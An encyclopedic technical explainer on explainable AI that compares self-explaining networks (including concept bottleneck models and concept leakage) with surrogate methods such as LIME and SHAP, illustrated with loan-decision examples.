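# Explainable AI: systems that explain themselves and explanatory models inferred from behaviour

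## The two approaches and where the distinction comes from

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the branch of AI research that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. The need for it comes largely from machine learning. Early AI programs applied rules that people had written, and a record of the steps could serve as an explanation. A neural network instead computes its output from millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, few of which mean anything to a person on their own. Researchers take two main approaches to this problem. They can get the system to produce an explanation itself, or they can feed it many inputs and fit a simpler model to its outputs, without examining its internal workings.

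### A refused loan, explained twice

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to decide loan applications, and the network refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 a year. The network is the target model, the AI system whose decisions someone wants to explain.

The bank's engineers may have given the network an extra component that prints a reason next to the refusal, such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". This is explanation by introspection, in which the target model produces an explanation of itself. The explanation comes from a component that engineers built or trained for the purpose or, if the target is a language model, it can appear in the text the model generates.

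An outside analyst doesn't need such a component. The analyst resubmits the application with an income of £35,000, then £40,000, then £45,000, also varies the debts and the years in the job, and records each answer. After a few thousand queries, the analyst fits a rule to the answers: approve if the income is at least £45,000 and the debts are under £10,000. Inferring an understandable model of the target in this way is called model induction, and the rule is called a surrogate.

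Each altered application is a counterfactual, a changed version of an input that shows whether and how the output changes. A counterfactual can also serve as an explanation without a surrogate. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who learns that the bank refused the loan because their income was £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000. If f is the target model and x the application, the analyst looks for the closest x′ to x such that f(x′) is an approval. Wachter and colleagues point out that "explanation" in the earlier literature usually meant an account of an algorithm's internal logic, whereas a counterfactual describes how the decision depends on facts outside the algorithm.

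Which counterfactual is "closest" depends on how changes to different features are compared. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) gives the example of an applicant who could qualify by earning $5,000 more or by staying in the same job for another six months, and no natural scale settles which change is smaller. The paper also compares counterfactuals with notices that use phrases such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", which comes from a sample form that US regulators offer to lenders. The notice is vaguer than a counterfactual because it gives no amount. But an applicant who hears only about the nearest route to approval may never learn that some other feature counted heavily against the application.

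### When is an explanation accurate?

The obvious way to test a surrogate is to compare its outputs with the target's. Fidelity is how closely the two match over a stated set of inputs. If the analyst's rule and the bank's network agree on 940 of 1,000 test applications, the rule has a fidelity of 94% on those applications. The figure could be much lower for, say, self-employed applicants with irregular incomes. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the model-induction method LIME, therefore requires a surrogate to match the target only near the one decision it explains.

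Faithfulness, unlike fidelity, is how well an explanation reflects what actually determined the target's output. An explanation can have high fidelity without being faithful. Suppose the bank's network ignores income and uses only years in the job, and suppose that people with long service also tend to earn more. An analyst who fits a rule to the bank's past applications, without altering one field at a time, may find an income rule that matches the network's output in almost every case. The rule would still be wrong, and the applicant who acted on it by moving to a better-paid job would lower their chances, because their years in the job would start again from zero.

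This has probably happened in practice. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The fitted model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin (2018) objects in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race at all, beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history. A surrogate can use race to reproduce the scores because race carries some of the same information as those factors.

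Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, trace the confusion to the unstated assumption in many evaluations that two models give the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If that were true, perfect fidelity would guarantee faithfulness. The COMPAS dispute is a good reason to doubt it, at least when the comparison covers only the people in a dataset. Jacovi and Goldberg also found around ten terms in use for faithfulness or something close to it, including "fidelity", which adds to the confusion.

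Fidelity also makes sense only for an explanation that can produce outputs of its own. A sentence cannot, so researchers have a person use it to make predictions. Simulatability is how well an observer who has the explanation can predict the target's outputs on other inputs. Someone who has seen only the notice about insufficient income can only guess the outcome for a new applicant who earns £38,000. Someone who knows about the £45,000 threshold will predict a refusal.

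### Convincing and wrong

Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it as independent of both faithfulness and whether the model was right. The bank's notice about income is highly plausible because people expect a bank to consider income.

Suppose the text component learned to write from thousands of letters by human loan officers. Most of those letters cite income, so the component cites income too, even for an applicant whom the network refused because of a postcode. The training would not have penalised this error. Jacovi and Goldberg say that when a text generator learns from human-written explanations, plausibility dominates and faithfulness is not guaranteed. In their example, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation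 for the model's reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there.

Checking the explanation against the facts of the loan would not expose the problem, because the applicant's income may be too low for the amount even if the notice misdescribes what the network did. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Camburu that distinguishes faithfulness, which concerns the target model's decision-making process, from giving a correct argument for the answer. Asking people to rate the explanation fails too because, as Jacovi and Goldberg put it, people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

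An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users who trust the nicer-looking highlights will make better decisions, although the highlights don't reflect how the model reached its answer. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) therefore treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps users achieve their goals, as a third quality that researchers have to measure separately from the other two.

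Lenders in the United States must explain credit refusals faithfully, even when the explanation seems implausible to the applicant. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of US rules on notifying credit applicants, requires the reasons in a refusal to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a lender refuses someone because of the age of their car, for example, it must say so, even if the applicant cannot see what that has to do with creditworthiness.

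European law has moved in a similar direction. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, an Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to a faithful account of the procedure "actually applied", and that handing over the algorithm would not explain it intelligibly enough. It added that a counterfactual, which tells the customer how different data would have changed the result, could be an appropriate way to help give that account.

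### DARPA's three strategies

In August 2016, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, published a call for proposals that presented the two approaches as options for a single research programme. The call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), named three strategies for making machine learning explainable.

- **Deep explanation** modifies deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, so that a network learns more explainable features or representations, or acquires what DARPA called "explanation generation facilities". The class is wider than explanation by introspection. A network whose internal units correspond to recognisable concepts belongs in it even if it never outputs a word about itself.
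- **Interpretable models** are the product of other learning techniques, which yield "more structured, interpretable, or causal models" from the start. One example in the call is the Bayesian rule list, a short series of if-then rules that an algorithm learns from data.
- **Model induction** experiments with any machine-learning model "as a black box" and infers an approximate, explainable model from what it does. The example in the call is LIME.

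The inferred model is only "approximate". In an interview for AFCEA's *AI, Please Explain Yourself*, David Gunning, who managed the programme, described model induction as an attempt to explain what generally happens inside the black box, possibly without matching its exact algorithm.

Research ran from May 2017 to 2021. According to Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, eleven teams developed explainable systems and a twelfth worked on the psychology of explanation. The explanations were intended for end users rather than engineers, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of a system's recommendations to pursue, or an operator deciding whether to send an autonomous vehicle on a mission. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a set of slides for prospective bidders, Gunning (2016) listed the questions such a user would have, including "When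 can I trust you?". He described the goal as a user who could say "I know when to trust you".

That goal is more demanding than making people trust AI, because users who "appropriately trust" a system, in the call's words, also distrust it when it is about to be wrong. Researchers now often call the resulting behaviour appropriate reliance, which means following a system's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is called overreliance. Gunning and Aha concluded that no automatic score could establish whether an explanation achieved appropriate reliance, and that the programme would need experiments measuring people's satisfaction, mental model of the system, task performance and trust.

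### Introspection and justification

DARPA sorted techniques by how they produce an explanation, not by whether the explanation describes the target's internal process. Techniques in the same category can differ on the second point.

*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes introspection explanations from justification explanations. It presents a network that names a bird's species and writes a sentence about why. An introspection explanation describes how the model determined its output, for example, that this is a western grebe because filter 2 has a high activation. A justification explanation describes how the visible evidence fits the output, for example, that this is a western grebe because it has red eyes. Hendricks and colleagues chose to generate justifications because they thought people without a knowledge of computer vision would find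 them more useful. That choice is reasonable, but a sentence about red eyes can be true of the bird, and persuasive, even when the classifier relied on something else.

*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar distinction for a network that controls a car. Introspective explanations draw on the system's internal state and represent causal relationships between its input and its behaviour. Rationalizations justify the behaviour after the fact. Kim and colleagues thought that rationalizations could help passengers accept the car but would be less helpful for understanding or predicting what it does. They built both kinds, which differed in whether the text generator was trained to focus on the parts of the scene that the controller had used.

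Even the introspective version learned to word its explanations from people who watched videos of human drivers and wrote down what the driver was doing and why. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these "ground truth" explanations are often rationalizations themselves, since an observer wrote them and not the driver. Nobody could supply a human account of what the controller had computed. The bank has the same problem, because no sample letter its loan officers write will be a record of what happened inside its network.

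A system can produce explanations without introspecting. The labels can easily mislead, since DARPA cited the bird network as an example of deep explanation although the network's designers had deliberately set introspection aside. In its call, DARPA also suggested, under model induction, that story generation might "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. "Explanation by introspection" is therefore best taken to mean that the explanation comes from the target model. Whether the explanation describes the model's internal process needs to be tested in each case.

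### Two neighbouring approaches

A bank could avoid the problem by using a model simple enough to read. Rudin argues for this in high-stakes decisions and cites a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes, yet predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. Such a model is its own explanation, so the explanation can't be unfaithful to it. However, Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs checking. Some researchers made this claim about attention, the weights that a network places on parts of its input, but later work cast doubt on whether those weights are faithful explanations.

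Engineers can also examine the inside of the network with a separate tool. In the DARPA programme, a team at Charles River Analytics built CAMEL, a system that looks for user-defined concepts in a network's internal representation, runs experiments that include or remove those concepts, and builds a causal model of their effect. At the bank, an engineer might find the part of the network that responds to postcodes, switch it off, and see whether the refusal turns into an approval. This method differs from self-report because the network produces no account of itself for the engineer to trust. It also differs from inference from behaviour alone because it uses evidence from the network's internal activity, which the outside analyst testing altered applications never sees.

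## Networks built to explain their own decisions

Early networks that explained their decisions in words had two components, one that made the decision and one that generated a sentence about it. Later designs often make the explanation a step in the computation, so the decision depends on it.

### Three early designs

In the bird classifier that Hendricks and colleagues published in 2016, an existing network identifies the bird in a photograph as one of 200 North American species, with 84% accuracy. A text generator then uses the species name and the classifier's image features to write a sentence word by word, such as "a black bird with a red eye and a pointy black beak".

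The researchers trained the text generator with two losses, which are measures of error that training tries to reduce. The relevance loss is low when the generator gives a high probability to each word of a sentence that a person wrote about the same photograph. That alone could produce sentences that are true and unhelpful, since "this is a white bird with grey wings" fits several species. The discriminative loss therefore uses another network, which predicts the species from the generated sentence alone. Training minimises

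L_R − λ · E[p(C | w)]

where L_R is the relevance loss, w is a sentence sampled from the generator, C is the correct species, E is the average over sampled sentences and λ sets the weight of the second term. Choosing a word is an all-or-nothing step, so ordinary gradient-based training cannot pass through it. Hendricks and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead, which makes a sampled sentence more likely the better it identifies the species.

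The generated sentences scored 56.7 on CIDEr, which measures how many phrases a sentence shares with human-written ones and gives rare phrases more weight. A generator with neither the species name nor the discriminative loss scored 42.0. Two experienced birdwatchers also ranked the sentences of five versions of the system for 91 photographs. The full version had the best average rank, 2.78, against 3.11 for the generator without the species name or discriminative loss. However, a version given the species name but no photograph came second with 2.92, so much of what the birdwatchers valued could apparently have come from general knowledge of the species. That version produced the same sentence for every downy woodpecker, and so described a "red spot on its head" for a bird that had none.

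People had written the bird sentences as descriptions. For *Multimodal Explanations* (2018), Park, Hendricks and colleagues collected reasons instead. They gave people a photograph and the correct name of the activity in it, and asked them to complete the sentence "I can tell the person is doing [activity] because ...". This produced 54,090 reasons for 397 activities, and a similar exercise produced 41,817 reasons for answers to questions about images.

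The Pointing and Justification model answers questions about images and recognises activities in them. For example, given an image and the question "Is this a healthy meal?", an answering network outputs "no". An explanation network then takes the image, question and answer, and outputs a map of the supporting regions and a sentence, "because it is a hot dog with a lot of toppings". The training data contained answers and written reasons but no examples of where to point. For each task, human judges compared 1,000 generated reasons with human ones, using only cases that the model had answered correctly. They rated the generated reason at least as good in 45.1% of cases for questions and 38.2% for activities. When the same model was trained on descriptions instead of reasons, the figures were 34.5% and 22.9%.

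The driving model of Kim and colleagues, also from 2018, takes the latest four frames of dashboard video and the car's recent motion as input. Its controller divides the view into 240 regions, gives each an attention weight, and uses the weighted features to output an acceleration and a change of course. A text generator receives these commands and outputs a description and a reason, such as that the car is driving forward because its lane is clear.

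Kim and colleagues tried two ways of linking the text to the controller. Under strong alignment, the text generator receives image features with the controller's attention weights applied. Under weak alignment, the generator computes its own weights, and training penalises their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the controller's, a measure of how much the two sets differ. The version that produces rationalizations has no such penalty.

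Weak alignment produced the reasons closest to human-written ones, scoring 69.5 on a variant of CIDEr, against 66.1 for strong alignment and 62.0 for no alignment. When people judged 250 clips, they accepted 66.0% of the reasons under weak alignment, 62.4% under strong alignment and 64.0% with none, so weak alignment beat no alignment by only five clips. The best text also required a controller that attended to fewer regions, which raised its average acceleration error from 2.29 to 2.68 m/s².

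### What a match with human reasons measures

All three teams compared the generated sentences with human ones or asked people how good they were. Neither method examines the network that made the decision. Suppose a car brakes because of a shadow on the road while the traffic light happens to be red. A person watching the video writes "because the light is red". A text generator that produces the same words gets the top score, while one that produces the faithful explanation, "because of the shadow", scores close to zero. A high score therefore shows that an explanation is plausible but does not show what the network used.

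The results of Park and colleagues hint at this. They asked people to outline the evidence in each image and compared the outlines with the model's maps. For activities, the explanation network's map had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the human outlines, compared with 0.01 for the answering network's own attention. The explanation highlighted regions a person would choose, although the component that chose the answer attended elsewhere. Park and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their model a "third-person, post-hoc rationalization", like one person's account of why another person acted.

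Kim and colleagues took it as a good sign that alignment brought the reasons closer to human ones. It probably is, but mainly as evidence about the controller, which seems to attend to things that people also consider reasons for driving decisions. Testing the explanation itself would require erasing the red light from the video and checking whether the car still brakes.

Hendricks and colleagues ran a related check on their text generator by giving it the wrong species name. When they labelled a cliff swallow as a painted bunting, a much more colourful bird, the generated sentence included colours that were not in the photograph, so the label had partly overridden the image.

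Such sentences can still carry useful information. Park and colleagues showed people an image, a question and the correct answer, and asked whether the model had answered correctly, without showing them its answer. People were right 57.5% of the time without an explanation and 70.0% with one. The explanation network had received the model's answer, so a sentence about a man's smile reveals that the model answered "yes" when asked whether he looked happy, but not how it arrived at that answer.

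### Do attention weights explain a decision?

Alignment can make the driving model's explanations faithful only if the controller's attention shows what the controller used. Kim and colleagues point out that regions outside the attended area cannot affect the output, which at least rules out some reasons for it. But they acknowledge that a region with a high attention weight may have no effect.

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights explain the outputs of text models. They found that the weights often correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changes when the word is removed. They also searched for alternative weights and, for many inputs, found a very different set that left the output almost unchanged. They argued that if two such different sets of weights are consistent with the same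 output, neither can be presented as the reason for it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each input and imposed them on a model that had learned with different ones, without showing that a trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained entire models to match the original predictions while using different attention weights. When they transferred the weights to a simpler model that processed each word separately, the original weights were more useful than those from the new models, which suggests that the originals contained real information about the words. They also argued that a decision can have more than one valid explanation, so finding an alternative doesn't refute the original.

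The two papers partly disagree about what an explanation has to be. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) cites both as evidence that attention weights do not, in general, faithfully reflect a model's decision process. That conclusion is stronger than Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply, which argued only that the earlier tests had not ruled out attention as an explanation. A safe way to use attention weights is to treat them as a guess about what mattered, then check that guess by changing the input.

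### Deciding from named concepts

A concept bottleneck model has no separate explainer. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea in which a network first predicts concepts that people have named, and then makes its decision from those predictions alone:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the input, such as a knee x-ray. The first stage, g, turns x into a list of concept scores ĉ, such as scores for bone spurs and a narrow joint space. The second stage, f, turns these scores into the decision ŷ, in this case the severity of arthritis. Because f has no access to x, the x-ray can affect the decision only through the concept scores.

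Suppose a bank's network reads an applicant's bank statements and outputs 0.1 for "stable income" and 0.9 for "low debts". The second stage approves a loan if three times the income score plus twice the debt score is at least 3. The total is 2.1, so the network refuses the loan. A loan officer who has seen the applicant's payslips changes "stable income" to 1, which raises the total to 4.8, and the network approves. If the officer changes only "low debts" to 1, the total is 2.3 and the refusal stands. The first edit corrects the decision, and comparing the two shows that the low income score caused the refusal.

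Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by using the true concept values from their data. On the x-rays, graded on a scale from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the root-mean-square error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. They note that a real radiologist would sometimes make mistakes and that a proper test would need human studies.

They trained the two stages in three ways:

- **Independent training** teaches f to predict the decision from the true concepts.
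- **Sequential training** first trains g, then teaches f to use its predictions.
- **Joint training** trains both stages at once and minimises the error in the decision plus λ times the error in the concepts.

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays, where the joint model had an error of 0.418 and a conventional network 0.441. On the bird photographs, with 112 concepts such as wing colour, the conventional network misidentified 17.5% of birds, the joint model 19.9% and the independent model 24.0%. Joint training was more accurate than independent training because it could adjust the concept scores to help identify the species, but this makes it less certain that the scores still mean what their names suggest. In one jointly trained x-ray model with a very low λ, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the predicted grades slightly less accurate.

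### Concept leakage

Concept leakage occurs when concept scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this clearly in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* with a model that told odd handwritten digits from even ones, built on just two concepts: whether the digit is a four and whether it is a five. They removed all fours and fives from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no". A model that used only the concepts should then have been right 50% of the time, but theirs was right 69% of the time.

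The second stage had received probabilities, not yes-or-no answers. A seven might get a probability of 0.03 of being a four, and a three might get 0.001. Both amount to "no", but the difference helps the second stage tell the digits apart. Mahinpei and colleagues had trained the concept stage without reference to odd and even numbers, so separate training doesn't prevent leakage.

Joint training can make predicted concepts carry even more unintended information. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) predicted arthritis severity from one concept at a time. For the first concept, the error was 0.49 with joint training, 0.58 with independent training and 0.62 when the model received the concept's true value. A predicted concept can hardly predict severity better than the true one unless it carries extra information, which may have little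 to do with the concept's name. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that encoded the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" and used it to help classify people as male.

Leakage also undermines editing. If the score for "curved beak" tracks the species as a whole, and the second stage has learned to use it that way, a person who corrects the score to match the beak unintentionally changes the evidence about the species.

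Rounding each score to yes or no removes some of the hidden information, but not always enough. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept labels, chosen by majority vote, to reduce annotation errors. A network can therefore match every concept label by recognising the species and reproducing its list, even for a bird whose wings are out of view.

### How much accuracy depends on leakage

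In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examined this on CUB, the bird photographs that both Hendricks and Koh used. They trained classifiers only on the human concept annotations for each photograph. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds, whereas the reported accuracy of widely used concept models is over 70%. The annotations are noisy, with one annotator per photograph, so Saralajew and colleagues treat their figure as a rough reference, not a ceiling. But the gap is too large to attribute the extra accuracy to the named concepts without further evidence.

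They then restricted a network so that each concept score could depend only on a small patch of the image. The accuracy of a simple classifier using these scores fell from 72% to 43%, close to what the annotations support. The accuracy of the concept predictions also fell, from 95.8% to 90.4%. Even in this network, the scores for wing and tail concepts often came from the bird's head, which is a good guide to the species. Training on separate labels for each photograph reduced the problem but did not solve it.

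The audit also covered concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) had already warned that this richer representation tends to amplify leakage. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that a concept refers to, the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, but the concept's score fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, which someone watching the scores would barely notice.

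Espinosa Zarlenga defends some leakage as necessary. Lists of concepts are usually incomplete, and no model can reliably recognise reptiles from concepts that don't include scales. With only 22 of the bird concepts, a strict bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds, while a model with the same concepts and 500 additional unnamed values identified 73.3%. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the unnamed values supply what the concepts lack and the information about each concept stays where a person can edit it. To encourage this, training also penalises errors in the decision when all the predicted concepts are replaced with their true values.

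With that loss, edits improved the leaky model's decisions, and its concept scores were almost as accurate as the strict model's. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the five values with the largest weights were the same in both models. These results are good evidence that people can correct such a model, but weaker evidence that its concepts explain its decisions. Comparing five large weights reveals little about the combined effect of 500 small ones, and doesn't explain the additional 26 percentage points of accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that even a strict model can only partly explain its predictions if its list of concepts is incomplete. That seems too strong, because the concept values in a strict bottleneck fully determine the decision, even if it is a bad one.

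A network can have a low leakage score even when its concepts do not explain its answers. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures leakage as how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the answer than the true concepts do. An energy-based variant scored 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for a standard bottleneck, but the variant predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so the concepts do not explain its answers.

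Some recent designs do better on more direct tests. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) presents a model that accounts for dependencies between concepts, which might have introduced a new source of leakage. The model showed no sign of leakage in two tests. One shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model, after which accuracy should fall to chance. The other replaces every predicted concept with its true value, which should not reduce accuracy. But neither test would necessarily detect a "wing" score that came from the bird's head.

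### Concept bottlenecks in language models

Researchers have recently extended built-in explanation to language models, where no short list of concepts could cover everything a text might be about. Strict bottleneck models, which predict only from named concepts, often lose accuracy, and the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes hybrid designs as a response to this loss. Hybrid designs add a second pathway for information that the named concepts don't cover.

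The largest example here is Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built a library of over 33,000 concepts and trained an automatic annotator to label more than a trillion tokens of text with them. A concept layer sits just before the model's output. The score of each possible next word is an exact sum of contributions from known concepts, unnamed concepts and a residual that neither covers. A user can change the generated text by strengthening or suppressing a concept.

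Networks built to explain themselves appear to perform only modestly worse than conventional ones. Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of computing power, and found that the layer reduced performance by a small amount that stayed constant with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) also reports a "modest interpretability tax", for a different design at the much smaller scale of GPT-2.

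In the Guide Labs experiments, larger models predicted concepts more accurately and relied less on the residual. But an exact sum shows only how much each component contributed to a word. A component labelled "contract law" could still carry information about something else, just as the digit model's score for "four" carried information about odd and even numbers.

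## Inferring an explanatory model from inputs and outputs

Model induction needs no built-in explanation, only the ability to query the target and read its outputs. It has four steps:

1. Choose some inputs, such as past loan applications or altered versions of one application.
2. Submit them to the target model and record its outputs.
3. Fit a readable model, such as a weighted sum, a set of rules or a decision tree, to those outputs.
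4. Compare this surrogate with the target on fresh inputs that played no part in the fitting.

The surrogate learns to predict the target's outputs rather than the borrowers' actual outcomes, so a good surrogate also reproduces the target's mistakes.

Fidelity depends on the inputs chosen for the fourth step, so *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) separates the inputs used to fit a surrogate from the inputs used to judge it. An analyst who wants to know how a bank treats its real applicants should test the surrogate on realistic records, even if it was fitted to odd ones. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting how the analyst defined the neighbourhood of an input, how well the surrogate fits there, and whether repeating the random sampling changes the explanation.

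A very small loan model makes the methods easy to compare. It uses two yes/no features, high income (I) and past default (D), and outputs a score. The bank approves applicants who score at least 0.5.

| Applicant | I | D | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low income, no default | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| High income, no default | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Low income, past default | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| High income, past default | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |

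The bank has refused the loan to the applicant in the last row, (1,1), who wants an explanation. Since only four inputs are possible, each surrogate is easy to check against the whole model.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a surrogate model around one input. It is model-agnostic because it treats any target model as a black box.

LIME first describes the input as a list of ones and zeros, which record whether features that people can understand are present. These features are words in a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. The target may use different features internally. LIME then creates variants by changing randomly chosen ones to zeros, which deletes words or greys out patches, and submits each variant to the target. Finally, it fits a simple model to the outputs, giving more weight to variants that resemble the original.

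Ribeiro and colleagues write the explanation of an input x as the solution to a minimisation problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the target, and G is the class of allowed surrogates g, usually weighted sums. The first term is the weighted disagreement between the surrogate and the target:

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum covers all the variants. Here z is a variant in the form the target accepts, and z′ is the same variant written as a list of ones and zeros. The variant's weight, π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), shrinks as its distance D from the original x grows, and σ sets how quickly.

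The second term, Ω(g), penalises complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues limit the surrogate to K words by setting Ω(g) to infinity for any surrogate that uses more. Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so LIME selects K words with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero, and then computes their weights by least squares.

Such an explanation can expose a bad model that scores well on a standard test. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that one prediction depended on message-header words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a pattern specific to this dataset that would not help it classify messages from elsewhere.

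LIME can only give explanations that its list of ones and zeros can express. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no set of patches can explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone belongs to the whole image. They also warn that a weighted sum may not be faithful to the target model if that model is highly nonlinear even close to the input.

### Two explanations of the same refusal

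The loan model has this second problem. Fitting a weighted sum to its four scores, with equal weights, gives

score ≈ 0.3 + 0.4·I − 0.3·D

The fit accounts for 86% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.86). It predicts 0.4 for the applicant, whose true score is 0.3. Income appears to be the more important feature.

LIME would give more weight to inputs that resemble the applicant. Suppose the weight halves for each feature that differs from (1,1), so that the four inputs have weights of 1, ½, ½ and ¼. This is LIME's own weighting formula, with D² equal to the number of changed features and σ² equal to about 1.44. The fit becomes

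score ≈ 0.38 + 0.33·I − 0.37·D

The prediction for the applicant improves to 0.34, but past default is now the more important feature. If the surrogate could keep only one feature, it would keep income in the first fit and past default in the second, so the applicant would get a different reason even though the bank model is the same.

The usual checks would not show which reason to prefer. The second fit has a weighted R² of 0.87, almost the same as the first. Both fits put all four applicants on the correct side of the 0.5 cut-off, so both have 100% fidelity to the bank's decisions.

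The cause is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of the other. A high income adds 0.6 to the score of someone with no past default but only 0.2 to the score of someone with one. A past default subtracts 0.1 at a low income and 0.5 at a high income. A weighted sum has only one coefficient for income, so its value falls between 0.6 and 0.2. With equal weights, it is the midpoint, 0.4. With the second set of weights, two-thirds of the weight falls on people with a past default, like the applicant, and the coefficient drops to 0.33.

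No choice of weights can remove the problem, because no additive formula can express an interaction. One extra term solves it:

score = 0.2 + 0.6·I − 0.1·D − 0.4·I·D

This formula reproduces all four scores exactly, but it no longer gives each feature a single number for its importance, which many users want from an explanation.

Burger points out that if a target contains interactions, two linear surrogates with different weights can describe different aspects of its behaviour, and neither is necessarily wrong. In Burger's experiments on census data, changing how the variants were sampled altered the coefficients without a comparable change in how well the surrogates matched the target.

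### Shapley values

Another way to choose the coefficients is to use the Shapley value, which in game theory divides a team's winnings among its players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) use it to divide a model's output among its features, a method they call SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations).

The calculation starts from a baseline input and adds the applicant's features one at a time. The order matters if the features interact, so the Shapley value averages over every order. For feature i out of M features,

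φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of features that doesn't contain i. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only those features are known. The second bracket is the change in output when i is added to S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

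The loan model has only two orders. Suppose the baseline is (0,0), an applicant with a low income and no past default:

- **Income first.** A high income raises the score from 0.2 to 0.8, a change of +0.6. Adding the default then lowers it from 0.8 to 0.3, a change of −0.5.
- **Default first.** The default lowers the score from 0.2 to 0.1, a change of −0.1. Adding the high income then raises it from 0.1 to 0.3, a change of +0.2.

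The average is +0.4 for income and −0.3 for past default. They sum to +0.1, the difference between the applicant's score of 0.3 and the baseline's 0.2.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, once the meaning of a missing feature is fixed, Shapley values are the only additive explanations that satisfy three conditions. Local accuracy requires the contributions to add up to the model's output for the input being explained. Missingness requires absent features to receive a contribution of zero. Consistency requires that the contribution assigned to a feature not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to the output as before in every combination of features.

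This result is a good reason to prefer Shapley values to an arbitrary set of weights, but an additive explanation still has to compromise, and the result only specifies which compromise to use. In the loan model, the interaction lowers the applicant's score by 0.4, and the Shapley calculation assigns half of this to each feature. Income's effect falls from +0.6 to +0.4, and the default's from −0.1 to −0.3. The applicant would not learn from these two numbers that a high income is worth much less to someone who has defaulted.

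### How SHAP estimates the values

Computing SHAP values exactly requires an output for every subset of features. Twenty features have over a million subsets, so SHAP usually estimates the values from a sample.

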